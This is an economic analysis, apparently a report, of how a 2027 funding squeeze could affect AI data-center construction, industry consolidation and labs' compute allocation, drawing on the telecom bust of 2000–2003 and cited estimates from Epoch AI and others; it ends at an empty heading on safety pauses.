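Ramzanali worries that trouble will spread because the largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of one another. Shared ownership spreads losses, but it does not oblige anyone to pay. If Anthropic's shares halved in value, Google would report a large loss without having to pay any cash. Guarantees and leases are more dangerous, because they require payment on a fixed date and one missed payment can cause another.

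Most of the losses would come from shares in large, profitable companies that never come close to default, rather than from the companies that run out of money first. In Stefan Hepp's stress test, shareholders lose at least a hundred times as much as lenders. CoreWeave's entire debt is about a third of Oracle's and tiny next to the market value of Nvidia or Microsoft.

### The telecom bust of 2000–2003

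American telecom companies went through something similar after borrowing heavily in the late 1990s to lay fiber-optic cable. Their yearly capital spending fell by about half between 2000 and 2003. The first to fail were mostly young companies that were still losing money and needed new loans to finish their networks. ICG Communications filed for bankruptcy in November 2000, NorthPoint in January 2001 and Winstar that April.

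Winstar's case is especially relevant because it had borrowed from Lucent, its equipment supplier. Winstar filed for bankruptcy after Lucent refused to lend it more, and Lucent lost the loans and a customer. Nvidia and Broadcom could face the same choice between supporting a weak customer and accepting the loss.

The largest failures came later. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom filed in July with more than $100 billion of assets. WorldCom had also committed accounting fraud, so the fall in demand was not its only problem. Almost three years passed between the first of these failures and the recovery in investment, which suggests that an AI funding squeeze starting in 2027 might not cause its largest failures until 2028 or 2029.

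The fiber networks remained after many of their owners failed. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for a 61.5% stake in Global Crossing, whose network had cost many billions. Level 3, a fiber company that avoided bankruptcy, bought several of its rivals over the next decade, including Global Crossing in 2011. Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom. Only a small part of the new fiber was in use when the boom ended, and the resulting glut of cheap capacity later helped video services such as YouTube and Netflix.

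AI chips would lose much more of their useful life than fiber did while waiting for new owners. Global Crossing spent nearly two years in bankruptcy, which made little difference to cables that can last for decades. Chips with a five-year life would lose nearly two-fifths of it over the same period. Owners of old fiber could also increase its capacity by attaching better equipment at each end, but chip owners have no similar way to make old chips faster. The parts of an AI campus most like fiber are the building and its grid connection, which make up just under a third of the campus's cost.

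The present boom is safer than the telecom boom in other ways. Much of the new fiber never carried traffic, while AI companies are short of chips and are paying high prices for more. Several of the biggest builders also have large profits from other businesses, which Winstar and Global Crossing never had. The telecom bust is therefore better evidence of the order in which companies fail than of how likely they are to fail.

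### Would the largest companies get larger?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The mergers of American railroads after a financial panic in 1873 are weak evidence that AI companies would merge quickly. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts that seven groups of financiers eventually held about two-thirds of the country's track. But that took three decades and included a second panic in 1893.

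The telecom bust gives Wheeler's argument more support, since Level 3 and Verizon ended up with much of what their rivals had built. In AI, Anthropic could do the same. With $50 billion, a fifth of its cash, it could buy about 1.2 gigawatts at Van Nieuwerburgh's price for a new campus, or 2.4 gigawatts if distressed sellers accepted half that price. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could buy more.

Large companies can also absorb a lab without formally buying it. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller lab, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. If funding tightened, cloud companies could also accept shares as payment from a lab that could not cover its bill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already own shares in labs that rent their computers, so this would be a small step for them.

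A glut could make compute cheap enough for new companies to enter. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly $600 million at 7 cents each. Epoch AI's model data center costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Someone who bought such a data center out of bankruptcy for very little could charge a small fraction of today's prices and still cover the electricity.

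New companies would still need a lot of money to compete at the frontier. Even at half of Epoch AI's estimate, a gigawatt of compute would cost more than $4 billion a year, and investors who had just lost money on AI would be reluctant to put that much into a new lab. Cheap compute would be more useful to universities, software companies and anyone adapting open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Princeton CITP suggests that these models could be the lasting asset that makes later innovation possible, as fiber-optic cable did for online video.

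Ramzanali wants Congress to turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud. That could widen access considerably, but Congress would have to prepare before a crash, because the chips would lose much of their value while it debated.

A bust would probably leave fewer companies able to train frontier models but more able to use them. Regulators could block the largest mergers, as Wheeler wants, but they would struggle to do so during a crash. American merger law can allow a company to buy a competitor that would otherwise fail and has no better buyer, and many struggling labs could argue that they qualify when funding is tight.

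## How soon would data-center construction slow?

If lenders pulled back in mid-2027, developers would start fewer data centers within months. Most data centers due to open that year would still open, because their owners have already raised most of the money. Chip deliveries would probably start to fall in early 2028, and the shortage of new buildings would be worst in 2029.

### From empty land to working chips

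The table follows a one-gigawatt campus through its stages, at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

| Stage | Typical time | Money | Who can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, permits and power | One to four years, sometimes much longer | Land, studies and deposits | The developer, which loses what it has spent |
| Tenant and loans | Several months | Commitments for most of the building | Lenders and tenants, until they sign |
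| Construction | 12 to 18 months | $13 billion for the building and power works | Lenders, if the builder breaks the loan terms |
| Chips and first operation | About five months after the roof is on | $28 billion | Buyers, for chips they have not firmly ordered |

The first stage varies most in length. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, write that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, and that a grid connection alone takes seven to ten years in several cities. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction by satellite and sells its forecasts to investors.

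Data centers usually take 12 to 18 months to build, according to TechSpot. The largest campuses take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt (2026). Epoch AI estimates that fitting out the building, installing the racks and connecting them takes 150 days after the roof is on.

New developers tend to underestimate how long construction takes. DataOne, which was building for Nebius in New Jersey, planned to deliver its first 50 megawatts in four months. Some suppliers delivered late, and in mid-December 2025 half of the building still lacked chillers. The work took 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast.

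### Why builders usually finish what they start

Once construction is under way, an owner with access to money should finish the campus whenever

value of the finished campus > cost still to pay

To justify starting construction, a one-gigawatt campus has to be worth more than $41 billion. The remaining cost falls to $34.5 billion when the building is half done and $28 billion when it is complete. If the owner's estimate of the campus's value fell from $45 billion to $33 billion, that would stop a new project and probably a half-finished one, but the owner of a completed building should still buy the chips.

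Chips are the largest purchase for a data center and usually the last, so a company short of money can save the most by cutting chip orders. Buyers generally order chips only a few quarters ahead, so they could reduce deliveries within two or three quarters, though some contracts include cancellation fees.

Electrical equipment is harder to cut back because developers order it early. Several large manufacturers have already sold three to four years of output from their main product lines, and suppliers of on-site power systems commonly require a deposit of 10% to 15%. If one developer gives up its place in the queue, the manufacturer sells it to the next. A weak developer's failure could therefore help a stronger one finish sooner.

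### What is due to open, and who has paid for it

No public record gives the funding status of every project. Land clearing is a rough sign that a project is funded, since most developers arrange their money before they begin work. It is less useful for Google or Microsoft, which could pay for a project from their own cash at any time.

IIR Energy, a market research firm, expected about 37 gigawatts of data-center capacity to open in the United States in 2027. But by 4 August 2026, developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 of those gigawatts, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. The median project takes 18 months from clearing to completion, so a typical project that started clearing in August 2026 would open around February 2028. SynMax, which analyses satellite images, expects 2027 completions to total in the low 20s of gigawatts.

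| Year due | Under construction or already funded | Announced, with little sign of either |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 17 gigawatts in the United States | About 20 gigawatts, much of which will slip to 2028 |
| 2028 | Large phases of Hyperion, New Carlisle and Stargate UAE | Most other projects |
| 2029 | A few campuses, such as Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico | Nearly everything else |

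EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) says most projects aimed at 2027 are already progressing. That sounds more hopeful than IIR Energy's count, but it dates from three months later and probably covers a different list of projects.

Epoch AI's more detailed campus records measure computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would do the same work. The campuses in its June 2026 data add up to about 7.3 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of May. Another 5.6 million were due by the end of 2026, 8.6 million in 2027, and 8.1 million between January and April 2028. These totals cover only part of the world's supply. Even after Epoch AI expanded its tracker to 86 sites in September, the tracker covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

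| Campus | Main user | Total computing power by that date (millions of H100 equivalents) | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | OpenAI | 1.0 | November 2026 |
| Shackelford | OpenAI | 0.3 | January 2027 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.9 | February 2027 |
| Goodnight | Google | 2.0 | October 2027 |
| Abilene expansion | Microsoft | 1.5 | November 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not listed | 3.5 | November 2027 |
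| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 | January 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | 2.0 | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1.7 | March 2028 |

Three campuses (Goodnight, the Abilene expansion and QTS Cedar Rapids) account for about two-thirds of the computing power due in 2027. Nearly all of their capacity is due between September and November, so a four-month delay would push it into 2028. A lack of money is unlikely to cause that delay at Goodnight or Abilene, because Google and Microsoft can pay for them. At Cedar Rapids, QTS is the landlord, so its tenant would normally buy the chips.

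Epoch AI's dates for big, well-funded campuses have been reasonably accurate so far. Epoch AI originally expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026, and its later records show that phase running by mid-April. It still lists January 2028 for Hyperion's first phase, although Van Nieuwerburgh expects the campus to open in 2029. If he is right, the figure for early 2028 is too high by almost half.

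### A squeeze that begins in July 2027

Suppose developers would normally start 24 gigawatts of data centers a year, with construction times spread evenly between 12 and 24 months. If a funding squeeze halved the rate of starts from July 2027 to June 2028, 12 gigawatts of data centers would not be built, but none of them would have opened before July 2028.

| Year | Buildings that do not open |
|---|---|
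| 2027 | None |
| 2028 | 1.5 gigawatts |
| 2029 | 9 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 1.5 gigawatts |

This is a harsh assumption, given that American telecom companies took about three years to halve their capital spending after 2000. A milder funding squeeze would reduce the losses proportionally but hardly change their timing.

A shortage of money for chips would reduce new capacity sooner. If the owners of a quarter of the buildings due in 2028 could not pay for chips, another 6 gigawatts would open late. That would bring the year's loss to 7.5 gigawatts, nearly a third of a normal year's additions. But those buildings would already have power and cooling, so they could open within months of the money returning. Developers would need much longer to replace the buildings missing in 2029.

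Data centers that open late would have newer chips, which would partly offset the delay. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing power per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown by roughly 40% a year. If that continued, a data center that opened a year late could do about 40% more work than planned once it was running, but it would miss a year of work.

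### What could bring the slowdown forward

Lenders usually pay out construction and equipment loans in stages, and they can withhold the next payment if a borrower breaks the terms. If the lenders financing Anthropic's chips stopped paying after the roughly $24 billion due by summer 2027, about 30% of the racks would never arrive. But a lender that has paid for most of a building has good reason to fund the rest, because a half-built data center earns no rent and is hard to sell.

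A builder's failure would probably do more damage. Lenders would have to find a replacement, settle with unpaid contractors and renegotiate delivery dates with the tenant. That might take six months to a year, and the tenant could leave if it took longer than the lease allows.

Three companies look especially exposed to tighter funding. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, cites reports that SB Energy, a SoftBank company building mostly for OpenAI, needs $174 billion and has not completed a data center. Nebius has raised perhaps a fifth of the $250 billion it needs for 5 gigawatts of capacity. Nscale, a British neocloud, was running about 25,000 of its nearly 500,000 planned advanced chips in August.

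Nscale also has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (정승필, 2026) reports that Anthropic could end the contract if Nscale fails to fund its West Virginia site or misses the delivery deadline. Nscale needs the contract to borrow, so if one financing fails, it could lose the contract and then the whole project.

If builders like these failed in the summer of 2027, some of the capacity expected in late 2027 and early 2028 would be lost, so the slowdown would begin sooner than in the simple timeline. The effect on the 2027 total would still be modest, because Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are paying for so much of it. OpenAI is more exposed because it relies heavily on Oracle and SoftBank.

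### Projects that stalled in 2026

Money was the main cause of only a few of the year's setbacks. Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns* reports that the two companies dropped their plan to expand the Abilene campus after financing talks stalled and OpenAI was reluctant to provide demand forecasts. Epoch AI now lists the expansion under Microsoft, with 50% more computing power than the original campus, so OpenAI's loss of that capacity did not reduce the world's total.

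In Kenya, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 delayed a $1 billion data center after talks about government payment guarantees broke down. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* also reports that OpenAI and its partners halted planned sites in Britain and Norway, while energy costs, permits and strained grids were holding back projects generally. Oracle had already delayed several OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028.

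Crusoe, a data center developer, paused a Wyoming campus because it could not find customers, a problem that cheaper loans would not have fixed. It had hoped to sign Google, according to Collins (2026) in *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*. Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's first British site, at Loughton, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s.

Project Jupiter was well funded, with about 20 banks lending its developers $18 billion in 2025, according to Peck's *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (2026). The plan depended on two on-site gas plants each emitting just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that trigger stricter rules, but state officials found that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388.

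Oracle replaced the turbines with cleaner fuel cells in April, but these still needed gas from a new pipeline. New Mexico had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power to 2029. By September, Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* gave the planned launch as 2028, while Oracle still said the project was on schedule. The delay led to the force majeure notice that alarmed lenders.

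Slow construction can be hard to confirm. Tom's Hardware reports that SynMax's images from April showed six cleared plots at the ten-building Shackelford campus, with building work on only one of them. The companies denied that they were behind schedule. Epoch AI puts the first phase at January 2027, which fits SynMax's findings better than it fits the original target of late 2026 for the whole campus.

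National totals probably overstate the problem. Christian (2026) writes in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* that 47 large projects "have already fallen through" in 2026. Parekh describes the same count, from the data firm RegLayer, as projects that companies delayed or withdrew or that officials blocked, so some may still go ahead.

Data center cancellations doubled in the third quarter and halted about $64 billion of planned investment (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). EconoTimes puts 2026 cancellations that involved local opposition at $260 billion or more. That is about 6 gigawatts at $41 billion per gigawatt, though it could be 20 if the $260 billion excludes the cost of chips. Either amount is small compared with the roughly 600 gigawatts of proposed American projects that have yet to secure power.

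Most of those 600 gigawatts were never likely to open. Bernstein's analysts consider only about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible. That share of Van Nieuwerburgh's 509 gigawatts would be 178, close to the 183 he expects by 2032. Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that most cancellations involve speculative projects with no equipment on order. Their forecast for hyperscalers' self-built capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. They have a commercial interest in criticising rival estimates, but their explanation fits the evidence from Fairwater.

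### Power, equipment, chips and neighbors

Electricity is the main limit on what can open in 2027. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 gigawatts of data center requests as phantom projects, but real projects still have to wait while the operator sorts through the queue.

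Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own power, but the turbines or fuel cells this requires are also scarce. Transformers can take years to arrive because manufacturers wait three to five years for one component. Hitachi Energy's new American plant will not open until 2028. Delfineo (2026), summarising an investigation by the *Financial Times*, also reports shortages of electricians and pipefitters, with labor costs up to 30% higher at remote sites.

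Chip supply is a separate limit. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, a few companies make the fast memory they need, and new factories take years to build. If neoclouds cut their orders when funding tightens, Google or Microsoft could take some of the chips, and total deliveries would fall by less than the neoclouds' orders.

Local opposition mostly affects projects due in later years. More than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *Financial Times* research that Parekh cites. Few of the early bans covered places with large projects under way. In Maine, where the legislature passed a statewide ban that the governor vetoed, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts. EconoTimes describes more risk for projects due in 2028 or later, and names Texas and Georgia as high-risk states. Opposition and a funding squeeze that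 began in 2027 would therefore reduce capacity in the same years.

The losses from different limits overlap, so they can't just be added together. Suppose companies plan to open 37 gigawatts of data centers in a year, but only 22 can get power. If a funding squeeze stops 30% of all projects at random, it reduces the capacity that opens by 6.6 gigawatts rather than 11.1, because the other 4.5 would not have opened anyway. The reduction would be smaller still if lenders mostly turned down projects without power, as they probably would.

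### Why delays would make the money go further

A project that is waiting for power does not yet need chips, so each gigawatt that slips from 2027 to 2028 postpones about $28 billion of equipment spending, unless the buyer has to accept the chips anyway. If 5 gigawatts slipped, companies would need $140 billion less in 2027, almost a third of the $440 billion of debt that Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to sell that year. Physical shortages could therefore prevent a funding squeeze in 2027, or at least postpone it.

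The developer of a delayed building would be worse off. If it had borrowed the full $13 billion for a gigawatt at 7.75%, the rate TeraWulf's lenders charge, it would owe about $1 billion a year in interest while it waited for rent. A hyperscaler could easily pay that, but a small developer might default.

### How to tell which limit is at work

A drop in land clearing would be the earliest physical sign of a funding squeeze. If developers with power and tenants stopped clearing new sites, satellite images would show it more than a year before data-center openings fell. A drop among developers without power would be much weaker evidence of a squeeze.

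Waiting times and deposits for transformers and turbines help show whether construction is slowing for lack of equipment or lack of money. If the equipment is scarce, waiting times stay long and manufacturers can keep demanding large deposits. If developers run out of money, they give up their places in the queue, and waiting times shorten once no other buyers are left to take those places.

A finished building with power might have no chips because chips are in short supply or because its owner lacks money. If chip makers are quoting long delivery times to buyers with cash, a chip shortage is the more likely cause. If chips are available and rental prices are still high, the owner probably cannot borrow. Falling rental prices would suggest that demand has weakened.

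Monthly borrowing is a noisier sign. Global AI-related debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). Hyperscalers then borrowed $67 billion in about two weeks around the end of October, even though the earlier fall had looked like the start of a squeeze.

In late 2026, most signs suggested that power and permits were the main limits on construction by financially strong companies. Bousquin (2026) reported in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* that hyperscalers were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects in October, and Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) described new deals involving Amazon's cloud business, Blackstone and Hut 8 in early December. Money was already a serious limit for companies like Nebius and SB Energy, which had far more contracts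 than they could yet pay to fulfil.

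## Would labs cut training runs, experiments or service to customers?

A lab short of money would probably cut experiments and free services first. It would try to protect service to paying customers and its next big training run, which may take only a small part of its compute budget. Most data centers due in 2027 already have funding, so labs would fall short of their planned compute mostly from 2028 on.

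### What labs use compute for

A model's final training run usually has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts many tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Generating those attempts is a form of inference, and it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

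Before the final training run, researchers run experiments, generate artificial training data, and train models that the lab never releases. Labs also use their own models to write code and do research. All of this work, including the final run, counts as research and development (R&D). Most of the remaining compute goes to inference for customers.

The newest breakdown of a lab's compute spending comes from Anthropic's stock-market filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates a roughly even split for OpenAI in 2025. The table adds two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they listed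 in Hong Kong.

| Lab and period | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% ($4.1 billion) | 40% ($2.7 billion) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% ($142 million) | 21% ($38 million) |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% ($183 million) | 5% ($9 million) |

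Anthropic could probably cut a lot of research before turning away customers. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, which it based on press reports and calls somewhat speculative, suggest that Anthropic's R&D share held up or even rose as its revenue grew rapidly. OpenAI has less room to cut research, because it serves around a billion users.

Final training runs take up a small share of labs' spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. For OpenAI, they use an earlier estimate that about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to the final runs of models it released. That estimate is two years old and OpenAI's budget is now many times larger, but the Chinese figures make it less likely that OpenAI's 2024 split was unusual.

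Little is public about how much compute labs use internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. In one week of July 2026, research carried out by AI took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If R&D takes two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, ending all its safety work would free only about 4% of the total. That limits the savings from a cut that might look easy because safety work seldom brings in revenue directly.

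### How fast compute and its cost have grown

Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's compute spending is growing more slowly, but the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

| Measure | Yearly growth |
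|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Compute used in the largest training runs, 2010 to 2024 | 4 to 5 times |
| Cost of the largest training runs, 2016 to 2024 | About 2.4 times |

The figure for worldwide sales comes from You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The two figures for training runs are older, and growth in the size of final runs may have slowed since. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. If the largest run had grown four to five times a year since then, it would have passed 10^27 by 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that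 most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26. This only suggests a slowdown, because one or two of the models could have been much larger.

Even labs with plenty of money could not keep quadrupling their compute for long. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so for now they can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year. If world capacity kept growing at that rate, labs that started with 40% of it and quadrupled their compute each year would need about 62% after one year and 95% after two. Their growth would have to slow by about 2029 unless chip makers expanded production faster, and a funding squeeze would bring part of that slowdown forward.

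### What a smaller budget buys

Cheaper compute partly makes up for slower growth in spending:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

OpenAI's growth gives a rough estimate of how fast compute per dollar improves. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or 4.1-fold a year. If its spending tripled each year, compute per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year. Older measurements of AI chips found a similar rate, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every two years.

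As an illustration, take a lab that planned to triple its spending in a year but can raise it only 1.5 times. If compute per dollar rises 1.4 times, then

planned: 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times the compute

actual: 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 times the compute

The lab gets half the compute it planned because it spends half the money it planned to, and better chips do not change that proportion. It still has 2.1 times as much compute as the year before, and if it kept growing at that rate, it would reach the planned level about 11 months late.

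The example overstates how much compute a lab with long contracts would gain, because it assumes that all of the lab's compute gets cheaper. Suppose the lab spends $10 billion a year on machines at a fixed price, and only additional machines cost less. Raising its spending to $15 billion would give it 1.7 times as much compute, while tripling it to $30 billion would have given it 3.8 times as much.

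Rental prices could also move much more than 1.4 times in a year. Anthropic paid well above its usual prices for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, but by early December The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If rates kept falling, a lab with cash but few long contracts could get more compute than the example suggests.

### Why the largest run need not shrink

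Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a training run with

cost = *F* / (*P* × *u* × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where *F* is the number of operations, *P* is the most operations a chip can do per second, *u* is the fraction of that speed it achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For Nvidia's H800 chip, *P* is about 9.9 × 10^14. At 25% of full speed and $2.25 an hour, both in the middle of their assumptions for pre-training, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $250 million. The low and high ends of their ranges give roughly $120 million and $560 million.

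Anthropic uses several kinds of chips, and a run with a lot of reinforcement learning would cost more per operation. But a $250 million run would equal only about 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, so cancelling one would hardly solve a funding problem.

The next table continues the illustration. The lab has 100 units of compute this year. It uses 50 for inference and 50 for R&D, including 5 for final training runs. It planned to have 420 units next year but gets 210.

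| Use | This year | Planned next year | Equal cuts | Final runs protected | Final runs and customers protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 5 | 21 | 10.5 | 21 | 21 |
| Experiments and other R&D | 45 | 189 | 94.5 | 90 | 39 |
| Inference for customers | 50 | 210 | 105 | 99 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 420 | 210 | 210 | 210 |

Protecting the final training runs takes little compute from the lab's other uses, which get about 47% of what the lab had planned, compared with 50% if it cut all uses equally. The choice becomes much harder when customers want most of the inference the lab had planned to provide. In the last column, experiments get less compute than they did this year, even though the lab's total has more than doubled.

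A big run also needs many machines at the same time. If the lab did all 21 units of final training in three months, it would tie up 40% of its machines during those months, compared with 20% under the original plan. It could use fewer machines, but the model would come out later.

Cutting experiments too deeply would also make the protected training run riskier, because researchers use smaller tests to learn what will work at full scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't tell which of their ideas work. The model about to enter training might still turn out well because most of its experiments are finished, but later models would be worse.

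### Paying customers bring in the cash

Serving customers brings in the revenue that lenders want to see. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve its customers, so each dollar of that compute supported more than $5 of revenue. Cutting $1 billion of experiments would lose no revenue that year, but cutting $1 billion of the compute that serves customers could cost Anthropic over $5 billion in sales if those machines were all busy.

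Anthropic says in its filing that it wants to keep improving its revenue per dollar of compute, Forlini reports. That ratio was a little over $2 in the second quarter but fell to about $1.72 in the third. Investors will probably watch it closely now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. The quickest way to raise it would be to move machines from research to paying customers, provided enough customers were waiting.

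But a lab that neglects research could soon lose those customers. Unpopular models seem to have contributed to the recent slowdowns at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a new model looks more like a necessary expense than an optional investment. A lab could cut research to serve more customers for two or three quarters, but continuing much longer would be reckless if its competitors were still releasing better models.

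Google DeepMind faces the same choice inside a larger company. Google can give its chips to DeepMind or rent them to customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100 chips. The range is wide largely because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips. If lenders and shareholders wanted more revenue from Google's data centers, DeepMind could get less compute even if Google had plenty of money.

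### What labs do when compute is scarce

Labs were often short of compute in 2025 and 2026, usually because demand had outgrown the available machines. Their responses are still a useful guide to what they would do if money ran short.

Limiting users is the quickest response. In February 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, so it first released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers paying $200 a month. A month later, it limited image generation in ChatGPT after a surge in use. That August, Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of them. A lab short of money would probably start by limiting free users, since this frees machines without losing much revenue. But some free users later become paying customers, so the limits could reduce future sales.

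Raising prices reduces the compute a lab needs to serve customers and may also increase revenue. If a lab raised its prices by 20% and customers used 15% less, its revenue would rise by 2% and it would need 15% less compute to serve them. This works poorly when a competitor is cutting prices, as OpenAI did in 2026. A very large model may also need a much higher price to cover its costs. OpenAI charged software developers 30 times as much for text they sent to GPT-4.5 as for text they sent to GPT-4o, and stopped offering GPT-4.5 to them within five months.

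Smaller or more efficient models let a lab serve more people with the same machines. Li estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. A gain of that size would make it significantly easier for a lab to maintain service on a tighter budget, but part of it probably comes from newer chips, and a lab that could not afford them would benefit less.

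A smaller final training run is weak evidence that a lab has run out of money, because it can be a sensible choice even when R&D spending is rising. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, while its R&D compute budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion. Epoch AI thinks that a larger run would have taken more time and compute, and that strong market pressure led OpenAI to decide against it.

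Postponing a training run saves little. If compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, waiting six months makes a run about 15% cheaper, which saves less than $40 million on a $250 million run. Anthropic earns that much in about five hours at its third-quarter rate. A delay therefore makes sense only if the run is far more expensive or the lab urgently needs the machines for other work.

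A lab could also run fewer experiments by copying what works at other labs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. This might help explain why MiniMax spends a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs than the other two labs, but Denain and Wu find the evidence inconclusive. Excluding video models, MiniMax's share is at least 12%, close to theirs. Copying helps the leading labs less, because they have fewer competitors ahead of them.

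Better scheduling might spare some experiments from cuts. Research jobs leave chips idle while researchers fix errors, restart failed runs or wait for results. Anthropic already has software that assigns work across chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, Forlini reports. A lab short of money would have more reason to fill the idle hours with inference for customers who don't need an immediate answer.

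Keeping old chips longer makes sense for a company that is short of money but has enough power. OpenAI's 2024 fleet used about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, so at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 11 cents an hour. Renting such a chip costs perhaps $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so one that is already paid for is cheap to keep running. But if computing power per watt grows by 40% a year, chips made three years later would do about 2.7 times as much work with the same electricity. A company with cash but a limited grid connection would therefore replace its old chips. Labs that rent their machines would benefit from keeping old chips only if the owners offered them cheaper renewals.

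A company that owns its machines can also rent them out instead of training its own models. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, although Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 SpaceX's lab had the least compute of the five labs Epoch studied. SpaceX may have found renting more profitable, but its choice shows that a company with a frontier lab will sometimes prefer steady income to more compute for its own research.

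### Cuts for lack of money and pauses for safety

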